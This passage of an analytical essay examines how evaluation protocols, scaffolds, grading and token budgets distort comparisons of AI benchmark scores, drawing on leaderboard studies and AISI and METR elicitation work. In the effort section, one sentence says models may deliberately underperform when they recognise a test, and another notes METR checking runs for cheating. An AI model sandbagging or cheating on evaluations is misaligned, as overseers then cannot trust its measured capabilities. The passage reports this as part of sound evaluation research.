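The gap measured on one model also may not hold for a developer's other models. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran it 16 times, got an average of 55% with a standard error of 3 points, and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. That gap is 0.42 logits, compared with 0.09 for Opus 4.1. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that Anthropic's offset changed, but an analyst who had only the Sonnet gap would lower all of Anthropic's scores by far more than one who had only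 the Opus gap.

### Developers differ even under one harness

Without anchors, a developer's typical advantage may reflect the quality of its models as well as its protocol. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check because it studies Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which put every submitted model through the same evaluation harness, so protocols could hardly differ. The study covers more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and divides the variation in scores among several sources.

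Differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43% of the variation. The contributor (whoever submitted the model) accounts for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2%, and the type of deployment or tuning for 1.9%. When Hardy and colleagues control for model size, the contributor's share is still 7.8%. They attribute it to things the leaderboard does not record, such as training data, computing power and tuning methods. A further 3.7% comes from contributors doing better on some benchmarks than on others. If an analyst gave each contributor its own intercept on each benchmark, those intercepts would absorb both the overall and the benchmark-specific differences between contributors, which could not then be distinguished from protocol effects.

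The size of these shares does not carry over to the leading developers, because many submissions to the leaderboard were modified copies of a few base models and the contributor category also reflects factors such as missing documentation. But the study does show that contributors' results can differ consistently even when the harness is the same. So a developer's intercept is evidence about its protocol only if some model has been tested under both that protocol and another.

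### What elections do for pollsters

Political scientists have a similar problem with opinion polls. Each polling company finds and questions voters in its own way, which can push its results consistently towards one party. This bias is called a *house effect*. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman (2005) estimated house effects for five companies from 66 polls before the 2004 Australian election. He modelled a poll's expected result as the true level of support that day plus the company's house effect, and let true support drift a little from day to day.

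Adding 3 points to true support on every day and subtracting 3 from every house effect would leave all the predictions unchanged. Jackman used the election result to choose between these equivalent solutions. The governing Coalition won 52.74% of the vote after voters' preferences between the two main sides were counted, so he fixed support on the last day at that figure. He writes that "the model unravels" without this constraint.

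Before the election, Jackman had assumed that the polls were right on average, which is a sum-to-zero rule. In fact, the five companies had underestimated the Coalition by an average of 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.3. An online poll was 5.7 points too low and a mostly face-to-face poll was 4.9 points too low, while one of the telephone polls was almost exactly right. The rule would have put the Coalition's final support at about 50%, a tie, when the Coalition clearly won.

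Pollsters all question the same electorate, so differences between their results at a given time reveal differences between their house effects, though not a bias common to all of them. In Jackman's data, differences between companies accounted for 41% of the variation in results, and he could attribute this to their methods. When AI developers test only their own models, differences between their scores may come from the models or the protocols. Testing the same anchor models under each protocol helps separate the two, but it doesn't reveal a bias common to all the protocols, as an election result can for polls.

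A bias common to every protocol hardly matters for ranking models, because capability has no natural zero and the bias moves all the models together. It matters more for measuring progress. If every developer adopts a more generous protocol in the same year, that year's models will seem more capable than they are unless somebody reruns older models under the new protocols. The equivalent in polling is industry-wide bias, which Pickup and Johnston estimated for Canadian and American elections, according to *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022).

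A reference protocol that an independent evaluator applies to every model would come closest to separating a developer's protocol from the quality of its models. Bulut recommends running every new model in one fixed scaffold to compare models, and running a few strong models in every new scaffold to compare scaffolds. Epoch AI already uses consistent, documented settings for its own evaluations, but these produced only 23.3% of the scores that Zhu collected. Developers supplied 26.0% of the scores overall and 40% of those on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones.

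A reference protocol can also distort scores, even when its settings are the same for every model. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing. That score reflects the model's formatting more than its knowledge of science. Election results don't have this problem as a reference for polls, because the vote is the quantity that polls are meant to predict.

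Outside benchmarks could serve as a check. Zhu compared capability estimates with LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and found a rank correlation of 0.70 across 69 models. This correlation supports the general order of the estimates, but it cannot determine an intercept, because preferences are on a different scale from benchmark scores and depend partly on things other than capability.

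Jackman proposed using the house effects from one election to correct the polls before the next. Analysts could similarly measure a developer's offset on older models and apply it to new ones. This works only while the methods stay the same, and Jackman confirmed with all five polling companies that they had not changed their methods during the campaign. Developers often change their protocols between releases, and each change requires new anchor runs.

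## Whether a protocol helps every model by the same amount

An anchor run shows how much a protocol changes one model's score. Using the result to correct other models' scores assumes that the protocol would change them by about the same amount, or by an amount that depends only on capability.

### Invariance and interaction

Applied to benchmarks, *measurement invariance* means that models of equal capability θ have the same expected g(y) under a given protocol, whoever built them. For models X and Y under protocols 1 and 2, the *model–protocol interaction* is the difference between their protocol effects:

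[g(y_X2) − g(y_X1)] − [g(y_Y2) − g(y_Y1)]

Four scores are enough to calculate an interaction, but checking invariance also requires models known to be equally capable. The scores in this table are invented, and models X and Y are equally capable but come from different developers.

| What happens | X, plain scaffold | X, elaborate scaffold | Y, plain scaffold | Y, elaborate scaffold | Interaction (logits) |
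|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance holds in both scaffolds | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Invariance fails in both scaffolds | 50% | 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 0 |
| Invariance fails only in the elaborate scaffold | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.41 |

Suppose model X scores 50% with a simple scaffold and 60% with an elaborate one, while model Y scores 60% and 69.2%. Y is 0.41 logits ahead of X in both scaffolds, perhaps because its developer trained it for this kind of task. The elaborate scaffold still adds 0.41 logits to each model's score, so one correction works for both. If only X gained from the elaborate scaffold, no single correction could convert both models' scores.

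*Differential item functioning* is a failure of invariance on a single question, where models of equal capability from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, write the chance as σ(η_im + b_i + δ_if), where η_im is the contribution of model m's capabilities on question i, b_i is the question's easiness, and δ_if is the extra advantage of model family f, such as Llama or Qwen. These advantages can cancel out over a benchmark, so two families can have equal total scores even when many questions favour one or the other.

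Zheng and Yang looked for family effects in five benchmarks. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest family effects, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. The overall rankings barely changed. But some models from different families had originally scored within one percentage point of each other, and on four benchmarks 31% to 47% of those pairs swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves with the same mix. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the family effects made no difference beyond chance.

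Separate slopes for the protocols can represent an interaction that depends only on capability. Any other interaction needs an extra term for each combination of model and protocol:

g(y) = κ_bp + λ_bp·θ_m + ω_mbp + error

A common link omits the interaction ω. If the slopes are equal, converting a model's score from protocol 1 to protocol 2 is then wrong by the difference between the model's two ω values, and adding questions to the benchmark does not reduce this error. Estimating every ω freely would require one unknown per score, and a penalty on ω only limits its size. Common links are therefore useful only if the interactions are small compared with the differences between models that the analyst wants to measure.

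### How large the interactions are

Bulut estimated their size from public leaderboards, using the result of each run on each task. The equation for the chance that run a solves task j is

logit P = μ_m + γ_s + δ_a − b_j

where μ_m is the effect of the model, γ_s the effect of the scaffold, δ_a an effect specific to that run's pairing of the two, and b_j the difficulty of the task. Statisticians call this a *cross-classified* model because every run belongs to two groupings, by language model and by scaffold, and neither is nested in the other. Each kind of effect has a normal distribution with its own variance. The three variances show how much of the spread in ability between runs comes from each source. Setting the variance of δ to zero gives an additive model, in which a scaffold helps every model by the same number of logits.

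The 166 SWE-bench Verified runs date from October 2023 to September 2026 and include 83,000 task results. Bulut excluded two other runs with broken files, including one with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task as unsolved. Including them would have raised the variance of the pair effect from 0.29 to 1.67, because a false zero looks like an extreme mismatch between model and scaffold.

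Because most models appear in only one scaffold, Bulut also analysed the connected core of 35 runs, where models and scaffolds cross. A second test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard runs every submission through one evaluation harness and calls for five attempts per task. Of its 55 models, 29 appear in more than one scaffold. The table gives each source's share of the variance in ability, with 95% intervals where Bulut reports them.

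| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% for scaffolds is unreliable because it depends heavily on the prior. The split from the SWE-bench core is more trustworthy but imprecise, because the core is small. The Terminal-Bench shares are similar to those in the core and much more precise.

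Bulut's tests rejected additivity on both benchmarks. Removing the pair effect raised the deviance, a measure of misfit, by 228 on all SWE-bench runs, 185 in the SWE-bench core and 181 in the Terminal-Bench core. If the additive model were true, an increase above 4 would occur less than 5% of the time. But with hundreds of task results per run, the test can detect interactions too small to matter in practice.

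The pair effect has a standard deviation of 0.54 logits on SWE-bench and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench. A shift of 0.54 logits raises a 50% chance of solving one task to 63%. It changes the score on the whole benchmark by less, because the model is almost certain to solve or fail many tasks either way. Besides interaction, the pair effect includes random variation between runs and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the scaffold or a larger number of attempts.

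Variance shares also depend on which models and scaffolds are in the data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on scientific tasks. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. But the models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both scaffolds were simple loops of reasoning and tool use. With similar models and very different scaffolds, the scaffold could account for the larger share.

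A more practical test is to predict the scores of runs left out of the fit. On SWE-bench, 36 of these runs paired a model and a scaffold that appeared separately, but never together, in the runs used to fit Bulut's equation. The equation's predictions missed by 7.4 percentage points on average. Predictions made by adding the model's and scaffold's average raw rates and subtracting the overall average missed by 13.7 points.

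Double counting probably explains much of that larger error. If a strong model averages 70%, and its scaffold also averages 70% because teams used it only with strong models, the raw rule predicts 87% when the overall average is 53%. A better benchmark for the equation is the same model's average score in other scaffolds. That average missed by 7.2 points, so estimating the scaffold's effect did no better than ignoring the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, where teams more often tried the same model in different scaffolds and the same scaffold with different models, the equation did slightly better, missing by 4.1 points while the model's average missed by 4.9.

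### Why studies of the same leaderboard disagree

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Agent Psychometrics* that model and scaffold abilities are additive. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports instead that the better of two scaffolds depends on the model. Both papers used SWE-bench Verified results but tested additivity in different ways.

Ge and colleagues compared an additive model with a more flexible version that gave every combination of AI model and scaffold its own ability, which allows for any interaction between the two. They hid some of the task results and measured how well each version predicted them. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. The additive version reached 0.939 on SWE-bench Verified, only 0.001 less than the flexible one, and the two tied on Terminal-Bench.

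AUC is a weak test of additivity because it depends mostly on knowing which tasks are hard. If a scaffold adds 5 points to one model's score, the order of the predictions hardly changes. Ge and colleagues also tried replacing the sum of the model's and scaffold's abilities with the larger of the two. A scaffold then has no effect whenever the model's ability is higher, yet the AUC fell only from 0.939 to 0.937.

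Interactions between models and scaffolds would also have been hard to detect in their data. In the fit to all four of their benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared in only one run, so the fit could set each of those scaffolds' ability to match that run. On two of the benchmarks, every model ran in the same scaffold, so interactions could not be tested there.

Their best evidence for additivity comes from Terminal-Bench, where many models ran in the reference scaffold Terminus 2. Model abilities estimated by the additive fit had a correlation of 0.974 with those estimated from the Terminus 2 runs alone. The additive fit had included those runs, but when Bulut left them out, the correlation was still 0.95. An additive model therefore ranks AI models well over a wide range of capability.

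*Coding Agents Have Converged* tests for interaction more directly. For each of nine cases in which two models ran in the same two scaffolds, it calculates the interaction from the four scores. Six of the nine interactions were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In one case, an agent from the software company EPAM scored higher than the Agentless scaffold when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lower when both used GPT-4o. The interaction was 75.5 tasks, or 15.1 percentage points.

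These tests account for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for differences between submissions. The three submissions of EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 198 and 314 tasks, and the analysis uses their average, 263. Using only the lowest result would shrink the interaction with Agentless from 75.5 tasks to about 10. Some of the nine interactions may therefore reflect changes in a scaffold between submissions more than its fit with a particular model.

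The same paper fitted an additive model, with an R² of 0.989. This is little evidence for additivity, because a model with 16 free parameters for 20 scores would have fitted closely whether or not interactions existed.

Scaffold rankings are easier to reverse than model rankings. In Bulut's core, the standard deviation is 2.26 logits for model effects, 0.92 for scaffold effects and 0.56 for pair effects. A typical pair effect can therefore easily outweigh the difference between two scaffolds, but seldom the difference between two models. Bulut compared 15 pairs of models run in the same two scaffolds, and the order of the models changed in only two of those pairs, both with small gaps. An additive model can thus predict most results well even though it is not exactly true.

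### What causes the interactions

On leaderboards, teams choose which model to put in which scaffold, so the best-matched combinations may be overrepresented. Controlled experiments avoid this by running every model in every scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four general-purpose harnesses on three benchmarks. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, two of the models had these scores:

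| Model | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

The two models do better in different harnesses, so no change of scale can make the harness effect equal for both. The interaction is 1.58 logits, about three standard errors if the four runs are independent. It is one of the largest among 60 possible comparisons on this benchmark, so a typical interaction is smaller.

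Li and colleagues traced some of the differences to harness features that affect some models much more than others. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 of its runs on two benchmarks got stuck in a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually avoids this problem because it sets its own time limits. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

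*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, scores typically differ by about 2 points from an additive prediction based on the model's average and the harness's average. Each combination ran only once per task, so some of this difference is noise. The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 25.9 in the Goose harness, 24 points below the additive prediction. The interaction between model and harness can therefore be small on average but very large for a rare combination.

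Smaller experiments also suggest that a protocol's effect depends on the model, but they are less conclusive. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of four harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark, although OpenCode led overall. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules in five harnesses. One model had the highest compliance of the four in one harness and the lowest in another, but the overall test for an interaction between model and harness was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

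Training can also fit a model to a particular harness. Li and colleagues report that training with Polar, a system that trains models through existing harnesses, raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's developer, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model was probably already well adapted to Qwen Code and had more to learn about Codex. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) mentions a Nemotron model that used familiar tool patterns even in a harness that offered only a command line.

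Li and colleagues found that models did not consistently do best in their own developer's harness, as they would if this kind of training were decisive. Claude Opus 5 had its highest score in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never had its highest score in Codex. Ge and colleagues still warn that additivity may stop holding as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

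Another possible cause is that weaker models need more help. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones, and the gains were largest where the weaker model had been making correctable mistakes. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that a scaffold with planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of two weaker models on the easiest computer tasks. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76).

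Weaker models' scores could vary more between harnesses partly because strong models have less room to improve on a percentage scale. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives SWE-bench scores from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o in different harnesses, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. On a logit scale, these ranges are 0.74 and 0.24, so the weaker model's scores still vary more. But the comparison uses scores from different sources and treats two versions of Opus as one model.

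If weaker models always gained more from an elaborate scaffold, a flatter slope for that scaffold would capture the whole interaction between model and scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark for general assistants, after registering the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On the easier tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at most 13 for the three flagship models. On the harder tasks, however, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, or 14 points if those runs count as failures.

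A scaffold that divides the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer beat a simple loop on the harder tasks for the Claude models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Starace concludes that whether the scaffold helped depended more on a model's family than on its capability. A link with a single slope cannot represent an effect that depends on family. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other scaffolds, which may explain part of the result.

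### Grading and the separation between models

The way evaluators mark answers can change how sharply scores separate models. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models mark answers to MT-Bench's conversation prompts, first with a generic rubric from 0 to 5, and then with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers. The share of the variation in scores that came from differences between the tested systems was 4.8% with the generic rubric and 8.4% with MT-Bench's instructions.

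With the better marking scheme, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects consistent differences between systems. The better scheme's link has a steeper slope relative to its noise, so giving each scheme its own intercept would not be enough to make their scores comparable.

Judges can also disagree about which systems are better, which is an interaction between system and judge. With a single judge, even an unlimited number of questions cannot raise reliability above

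σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance of the interaction. For MT-Bench questions under the generic rubric, Anand estimates this limit at 0.60 with a varied pool of nine judges and 0.80 with six current models. A limit of 0.60 means that the interaction variance is two thirds as large as the variance between systems.

Asking judges to choose the better of two answers raised the limit to 0.986, but it introduced a different bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can remove this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

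The scoring rule can also change how much the choice of harness seems to matter. Yao and colleagues scored the same runs by average partial credit and by the share of tasks completed in full. Choosing the best harness for each model instead of one for all changed partial credit on new tasks by at most 0.14 points, but raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points. An analyst who looked only at partial credit would conclude that interactions between model and harness hardly matter.

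### Broad trends and close races

Defenders of common links can argue that interactions are, on average, too small to matter for studying broad trends, and the figures support this. In Ge and colleagues' fit, GPT-4 has an ability of −2.60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in their data, has 3.66. This difference of 6.3 logits is 11 times the standard deviation of the pair effect in Bulut's SWE-bench core. Averaging over many models reduces the error further, as long as the interactions don't all favour newer models. Even if they all favoured newer models by 0.5 logits, they would account for only 8% of the difference.

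The gaps between leading models are much smaller. The next table gives the chance that Gemini 3.1 Pro would perform worse than a weaker model when both run in the same randomly chosen scaffold. It uses abilities from Ge and colleagues and pair effects from Bulut, assuming that the pair effects are independent and normally distributed.

| Compared with | Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead (logits) | Chance of reversal, SWE-bench pair effects | Chance of reversal, Terminal-Bench pair effects |
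|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.22 | 39% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.96 | 11% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.65 | 2% | below 0.1% |

These chances would be somewhat lower if they reflected interaction alone, because the pair effects also include random variation and unrecorded differences between runs. But a leaderboard reader faces all of these sources of error. The lead over GPT-5 is safe, but the order of the top three models depends heavily on the scaffold.

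Anand's formula for judges leads to the same conclusion when applied to scaffolds. Across the full range of models in Bulut's SWE-bench core, a test in one fixed scaffold has a maximum reliability of 5.11/(5.11 + 0.31), or 0.94. Among models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the maximum is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.31), or 0.45. Replacing 0.31 with the smaller pair variance from Terminal-Bench raises this second maximum to 0.71.

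Scores on the SWE-bench leaderboard are close enough for interactions between model and protocol to matter. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that the top thirty submissions are within 8.8 percentage points of one another. That range is only slightly larger than the 7.4-point average error of Bulut's predictions for new pairs. The paper also reports no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of adjacent submissions in this group, even before allowing for interactions.

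A common correction for the scaffold cannot settle such close comparisons, because it moves every model's score in that scaffold by the same amount. Running the leading models in several scaffolds can, because independent effects specific to each model-scaffold pair average out. To reduce the chance of ranking Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the wrong order to 5%, an evaluator would need to run both in about 5 scaffolds if these effects are as small as on Terminal-Bench, or 16 if they are as large as on SWE-bench.

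## What a score assumes about how hard a developer tried

Evaluators who run models in the same scaffolds can still put different amounts of effort into each run. They can stop a model after two million tokens or fifty million, choose whether to fix a tool the model has trouble using, and try one setting or ten. Readers seldom learn which choices were made. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of academic papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on. People who use a capability score may therefore have any of three quantities in mind.

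A score can measure performance under a fixed protocol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has published time horizons for hacking tasks in which every model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The result shows how well a model performs with a stated amount of effort, though the same protocol may suit some models better than others.

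A score can also measure performance under each developer's best protocol, which most release announcements try to report. A lead under a fixed protocol can nearly disappear when models are compared this way, as Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2-Codex did on Terminal-Bench.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the highest score any feasible protocol could obtain and the score somebody actually got. Nobody can observe that maximum, because a better protocol may always turn up. "Feasible" also means little without a limit on money, time and access to the model. Safety evaluators still need to estimate the maximum because they want to know what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model, but a company with a fixed monthly budget for a coding assistant can ignore it.

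### Deciding what capability means

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Reporting the percentage of correct answers relies on classical test theory, in which a score equals a true score plus random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. Under item response theory, by contrast, two models with the same percentage can have different abilities if they failed on different questions.

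Jo and Wilson applied four measurement theories to the results of seven small open-weight models on eight language and reasoning tasks. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks, and item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Two theories that divide capability into separate skills gave different results for the models' social reasoning, because only one allowed for poor results caused by missing world knowledge. Jo and Wilson conclude that scores under different theories measure different constructs and are not directly comparable.

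Elicitation enters their argument through the error term. They propose writing the result on question i as

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i

where θ_i is the model's capability on that question, s the effect of the wording, r the effect of settings such as temperature, and g the effect of context such as the system prompt. (This g is unrelated to the scale g in the link equation.) These effects are systematic, so asking more questions in the same way doesn't remove them. To separate θ_i from the wording effect, an analyst has to assume something like this: across all natural ways of phrasing the question, the effect averages zero. Benchmarks usually contain one phrasing per question, often from the same few writers, so they don't sample that range.

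The assumption is harder to defend for effort than for wording, because nobody can say what the natural range of token budgets or engineering hours is. If an analyst sets the average effect of effort to zero across the protocols developers happened to use, capability is defined as performance at the industry's average effort. That definition matches none of the three meanings, and a model's capability under it would change if all developers tried harder next year with the same models.

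Defenders of a common scale can reply that a number doesn't need a clear definition if it predicts well. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI agents. Jo and Wilson discuss the similar view that benchmarks exist to predict real-world outcomes. They accept that prediction may be the final test, but argue that an explicit theory clarifies what the number predicts and where it may fail.

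The reply works for predictions made under similar effort. METR adapts its scaffold to each model, so its horizons and the scores in the index both come from evaluators who tried fairly hard. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the same models would do with twenty times the budget. The current index also can't serve as an independent check, because METR's time horizons are now among its 59 benchmarks.

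### Errors that go mostly one way

When the expected score is near 50%, Epoch AI's index treats a result 5 points above it as about as likely as one 5 points below. This is reasonable for chance variation in a model's answers but less reasonable for elicitation problems, because a broken tool or an exhausted budget can only lower a score. If a model scores badly because it ran out of tokens, the index counts the result as evidence of low capability, just as it would a real failure.

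A one-sided model adds a shortfall u that can't be negative:

g(y) = κ_bp + λ_bp·θ_m − u + error

Capability θ_m now refers to performance with full elicitation, and each score is a lower bound on that performance, apart from noise. Economists use the same approach, called *stochastic frontier analysis*, to estimate how far firms fall short of the most they could produce. One high score can outweigh several low ones in such a fit, because incomplete elicitation can lower a score but only noise can raise it above θ_m.

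The analyst can estimate the shortfalls only from how lopsided the errors are, and has to assume the shape of their distribution. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.449 logits, as in Zhu's price study, and their cubed deviations average −0.054, which means that large misses are mostly on the low side. If the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail, they average 0.30 logits. If they follow the positive half of a bell curve, they average 0.50 logits. Both assumptions match the spread and the lopsidedness exactly. For a model that scores 60% with an average shortfall, the first implies a fully elicited score of 67% and the second 71%.

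Both versions also assume that some scores have a shortfall near zero. If every evaluator misses the same useful technique, the loss is counted in the benchmark's intercept instead of in the shortfall. The model's frontier is therefore the best result anyone has achieved, which may be well below the best possible.

Apart from noise, scores can also be too high because developers train towards particular benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to proprietary models than they are. A one-sided fit makes this worse because it gives the inflated scores extra weight.

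Some patterns of effort can't be recovered under any assumed shape without outside information. A developer that falls 0.5 logits short on all its scores looks the same as one with less capable models, for the reason that applied to developers' intercepts. Effort that rises with capability is just as hard to detect. Suppose developers work harder on their strongest models, so that the shortfall is a − cθ. Then, leaving out the error,

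g(y) = κ + λθ − (a − cθ) = (κ − a) + (λ + c)·θ

This is a straight line with a steeper slope. If λ is 1 and c is 0.2, the scores of two models one unit apart in capability differ by 1.2 logits. A fit that assumes constant effort and a slope of 1.2 predicts exactly the same scores. A fixed token budget can instead make the slope too flat, and progress look too slow, if stronger models would gain more from extra tokens than weaker ones. Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, and more effort by the evaluator may not remove that shortfall.

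### What more compute adds

The solution is to vary the effort while keeping the model the same. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at AISI with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six ran in one simple scaffold on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. The group also reused AISI's results on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models.

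Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, far above most published limits. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the earlier part. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but if it kept repeating itself, a judge model ended the run. After each submission, the model was told whether its answer was right in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. Every model made five runs per task in each condition.

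The table compares scores at the typical published budget with scores at the study's limit, averaged over models and both conditions. Where published budgets vary, it uses the largest one. The last column is the gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
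| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the budget limit. The budget rose by only 37%, which makes it look in the fourth column as if a larger one would add little. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose more on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 8.3 points. The paper's margins of error for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the gains.

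McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved if any of its submissions is right, so the score can't fall as the model uses more tokens. Without feedback, a model may submit the right answer and then abandon it, and a user would not know which answer to take. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro. Feedback had its largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where the extra budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Such feedback would be available to a programmer with a set of tests but not to someone using the model on an open research question.

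A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit either. On HealthBench, more tokens in a single run added almost nothing, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten runs, the chance that at least one reached the passing mark rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget this way raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The best way to use a token budget therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. They describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

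### The elicitation gap in time horizons

In hacking tasks, the budget has an even larger effect on the headline figures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon for frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks were solved only in runs of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

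A token limit affects longer tasks most. Across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run rose nearly in proportion to the time the task would take a person. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these separate the newest models from older ones. AISI found that the newest models gained most from higher limits. Over the past year, the horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and every 67 to 91 days at the lower one. The lower limit flattened the measured trend, which AISI could detect only by testing the same models at several limits.

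Adding more compute may not always help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of compute across seven models, with no plateau. But in the later results that McFadyen and colleagues used, two of the five models tested on The Last Ones leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, apparently could not get further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

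METR tries to keep the gap small by adjusting the protocol to the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first run each new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set and check whether it had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The result is closest to the second meaning of capability, performance under a protocol that suits the model, except that one outside team adapts the protocol for every developer's models.

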